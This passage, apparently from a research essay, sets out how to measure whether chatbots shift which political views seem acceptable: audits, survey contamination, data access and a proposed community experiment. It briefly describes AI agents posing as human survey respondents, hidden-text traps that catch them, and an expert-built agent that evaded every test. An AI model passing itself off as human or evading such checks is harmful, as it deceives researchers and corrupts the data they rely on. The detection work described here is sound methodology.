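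The best remedy is to run an audit alongside the experiment, save every answer in full, and analyse the periods before and after each jump separately. Velez and colleagues also recommend independent audits to catch covert persuasion. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 on their audit, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, which is little compared with the cost of surveying thousands of people. Researchers can instead use one fixed version of an open model. Everyone then gets the same treatment, but few people may still use that model by the time the results appear.

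### Surveys and texts that AI has written

AI can also distort the polls that researchers use to measure public opinion. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) describes Westwood's research showing that AI can rig online polls. The 2024 race was so close that, by his calculation, 10 to 52 fake responses costing about five cents each would have changed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls late in the campaign (Euronews, 2025).

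Researchers disagree about how often AI agents answer online surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that almost all the people passed and many of the agents failed. One checked for typing that was too fast or too regular, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on the survey platform Prolific and 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

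Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked AI-written, although the figure for Mechanical Turk was around 16%. Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood points out that outsiders can't check the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Still, both sets of figures suggest that the choice of platform matters a lot, and that Mechanical Turk is a poor choice.

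Zhang and colleagues also found that contamination can distort a question about norms. They asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed the tests and 1.04 among those who passed. Some of those who failed may have been humans who used AI and sincerely thought it was fine. Either way, a researcher who ignored the contamination would have concluded that the practice was more acceptable than it is.

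If AI agents submit a growing share of survey responses, the results could look like a shift in the range of acceptable opinion. Suppose that 40% of people find a position acceptable and that AI agents call it acceptable 80% of the time. If the agents' share of responses rises from 6% to 16% between two surveys, measured acceptability will rise from 42.4% to 46.4%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

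Survey respondents who use AI to help with their answers are a separate problem. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. That doesn't prove they used AI, but the figure is much larger than the 6% above. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that AI-written answers were more alike and more positive than human ones, especially when they described social groups. Many such answers in a survey could therefore make the window appear to have narrowed when people had only started using the same writing tool.

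*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends tracking keystrokes, asking people whether they used AI and adding open-ended attention checks. The AI agents in its experiments often admitted to being AI. But when Zhang and colleagues gave an expert full details of their tests, the expert built an agent that they never detected. Running that agent cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1, so few people would use one to make money, but a political group might still use one. A study of norms should therefore change its tests regularly and follow the same verified people throughout. Interviewing some of them in person would be a further check.

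Collections of posts or articles need similar care. It is better to label texts that look AI-written and report results with and without them than to delete them all. Deletion would remove contamination, but it would also exclude one way chatbots could change norms, since readers see AI-edited posts.

The AI models that researchers use to score text can lean politically too. Cen and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o mini to turn the answers of the models they studied into numbers. A constant lean would largely cancel out of a comparison over time, but a lean that changed when the scoring model was updated would look like a real trend. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the whole archive with one fixed model. They can also have people from different parties check a random sample.

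### Access to private conversations

Audits show what a chatbot says to researchers, but not what people ask it. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, each study about 250,000 conversations with Claude (Anthropic, 2026). A researcher wrote a question, such as what kind of guidance the person wanted, and Claude answered it for every conversation. The researchers saw only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each, not the conversations.

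Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules. The groups were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. None of them studied political norms, but a future project could use the same method to estimate how often Claude describes a view as mainstream or declines to argue for it.

A badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic had the groups test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data. The categories also can't show whether a person who heard that a view was fringe later stopped expressing it. To learn this, researchers need conversations and survey answers from the same people.

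European law gives researchers two partial ways to get data on chatbot use. Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to civic debate. This covers a chatbot only if it is one of these services or, arguably, part of one, as Grok is part of X. Data-protection law also gives people the right to a copy of their own data, which they can donate to a study. But people willing to share their conversations may differ from other users, and they may become more careful about what they ask.

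Researchers can avoid the companies by running their own chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did. With the participants' consent, they analysed all 202,521 conversations from the treatment period and found that only 0.7% were about the midterm elections.

### Ruling out other causes

Even if the range of acceptable opinion changed after chatbots became popular, an election, a war or a new party could be the reason. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows how an experiment can rule out such explanations without a company's help. In summer 2023, X let users choose between a feed sorted by its algorithm and one that showed the newest posts first. The researchers paid people to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Donald Trump was under criminal investigation at the time, but this was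 true for both groups, so the investigations can't explain a difference between them.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the political attitudes of people already using it. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side didn't change with either switch.

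To find out why, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it were also more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. This would explain why switching the algorithm off doesn't undo its effect. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been more open to influence for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

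This result matters for studies of chatbots because the easiest experiment would be to pay current users to stop for a few weeks. If stopping didn't change which views seemed acceptable to them, chatbots could still have had an effect earlier. Users might already have learned which views seem respectable, and their friends would still be saying the same things. A better test would start with people who rarely use chatbots, although they are becoming harder to find and may differ from everyone else.

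The experiment on X has limits that a chatbot study would share. For most participants, the researchers relied on self-reports of compliance, and about 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed most or all of the time. X could have changed the algorithm during those weeks without the researchers knowing. The researchers measured people's opinions rather than how acceptable those opinions were, so the study is a useful model for designing a chatbot study but isn't evidence that the Overton window moved.

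### A study that could find a shift

A good study would use 120 communities that have their own online forums, such as union branches, student residences and housing associations. Researchers would choose communities where few people already use chatbots and recruit 250 people in each, since about a fifth may drop out. They would build a chatbot that answers questions and drafts posts for the forum, so that any change in private opinion could become public. The chatbot would run on one fixed model with no hidden instruction to take a side.

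Before anyone gets access to the chatbot, the researchers would audit it on 20 positions and record which ones it describes as mainstream, treats as fringe or refuses to argue for. They would publish a prediction for each position. They would repeat the audit every day on their own chatbot and the popular commercial ones. These audits would include users with different political views and some questions unrelated to politics.

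Communities would then get access in a random order:

| Time | Event | Communities with access | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | First survey, then access for 40 communities | 0 | 120 |
| Month 6 | Second survey, then access for 40 more | 40 | 80 |
| Month 12 | Third survey, then access for the last 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Month 18 | Final survey | 120 | 0 |

The last two columns show the numbers at the time of each survey. Comparing 40 communities with 80 is about as precise as comparing two groups of 53, slightly more than the 51 in the earlier calculation. The staggered start also provides a second test, because a real effect should appear again when the next 40 communities get access. At the $10 per person that Velez and colleagues paid for their final survey, four surveys of 24,000 people would cost nearly $1 million.

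The main outcome would be a combined score for the acceptability of the 20 positions, with a higher score meaning a change in the predicted direction. Surveys would also measure private opinion, perceived norms and willingness to speak. To check behaviour, the researchers would invite everyone to sign a petition, with a random half asked to sign anonymously and the other half under their names on the forum. They would also ask about local matters that the chatbot should not affect, such as parking rules.

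The strongest evidence for a shift would be a change in acceptability that matched the published predictions, reached people who didn't use the chatbot, and appeared in each new set of communities. A similar change in views on parking rules would point to another cause or a problem with the survey. If private opinion changed but acceptability and public signatures did not, the chatbot would have persuaded people without changing the range of acceptable opinion.

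A result close to zero at both six and 12 months would be evidence against a shift, provided that people had used the chatbot for politics. If ρ is 0.01, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.023 SD on either side of the estimate, or 1.2 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. An estimate of exactly zero would therefore make an average shift of 2 points in these communities very unlikely. Political groups could still have moved in opposite directions, so the researchers would also need to check each group separately.

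Even this study couldn't rule out a change that had already reached the whole country. If chatbots had influenced national newspapers and politicians, people in all 120 communities would have seen the effects, so researchers couldn't detect the change by comparing those communities.
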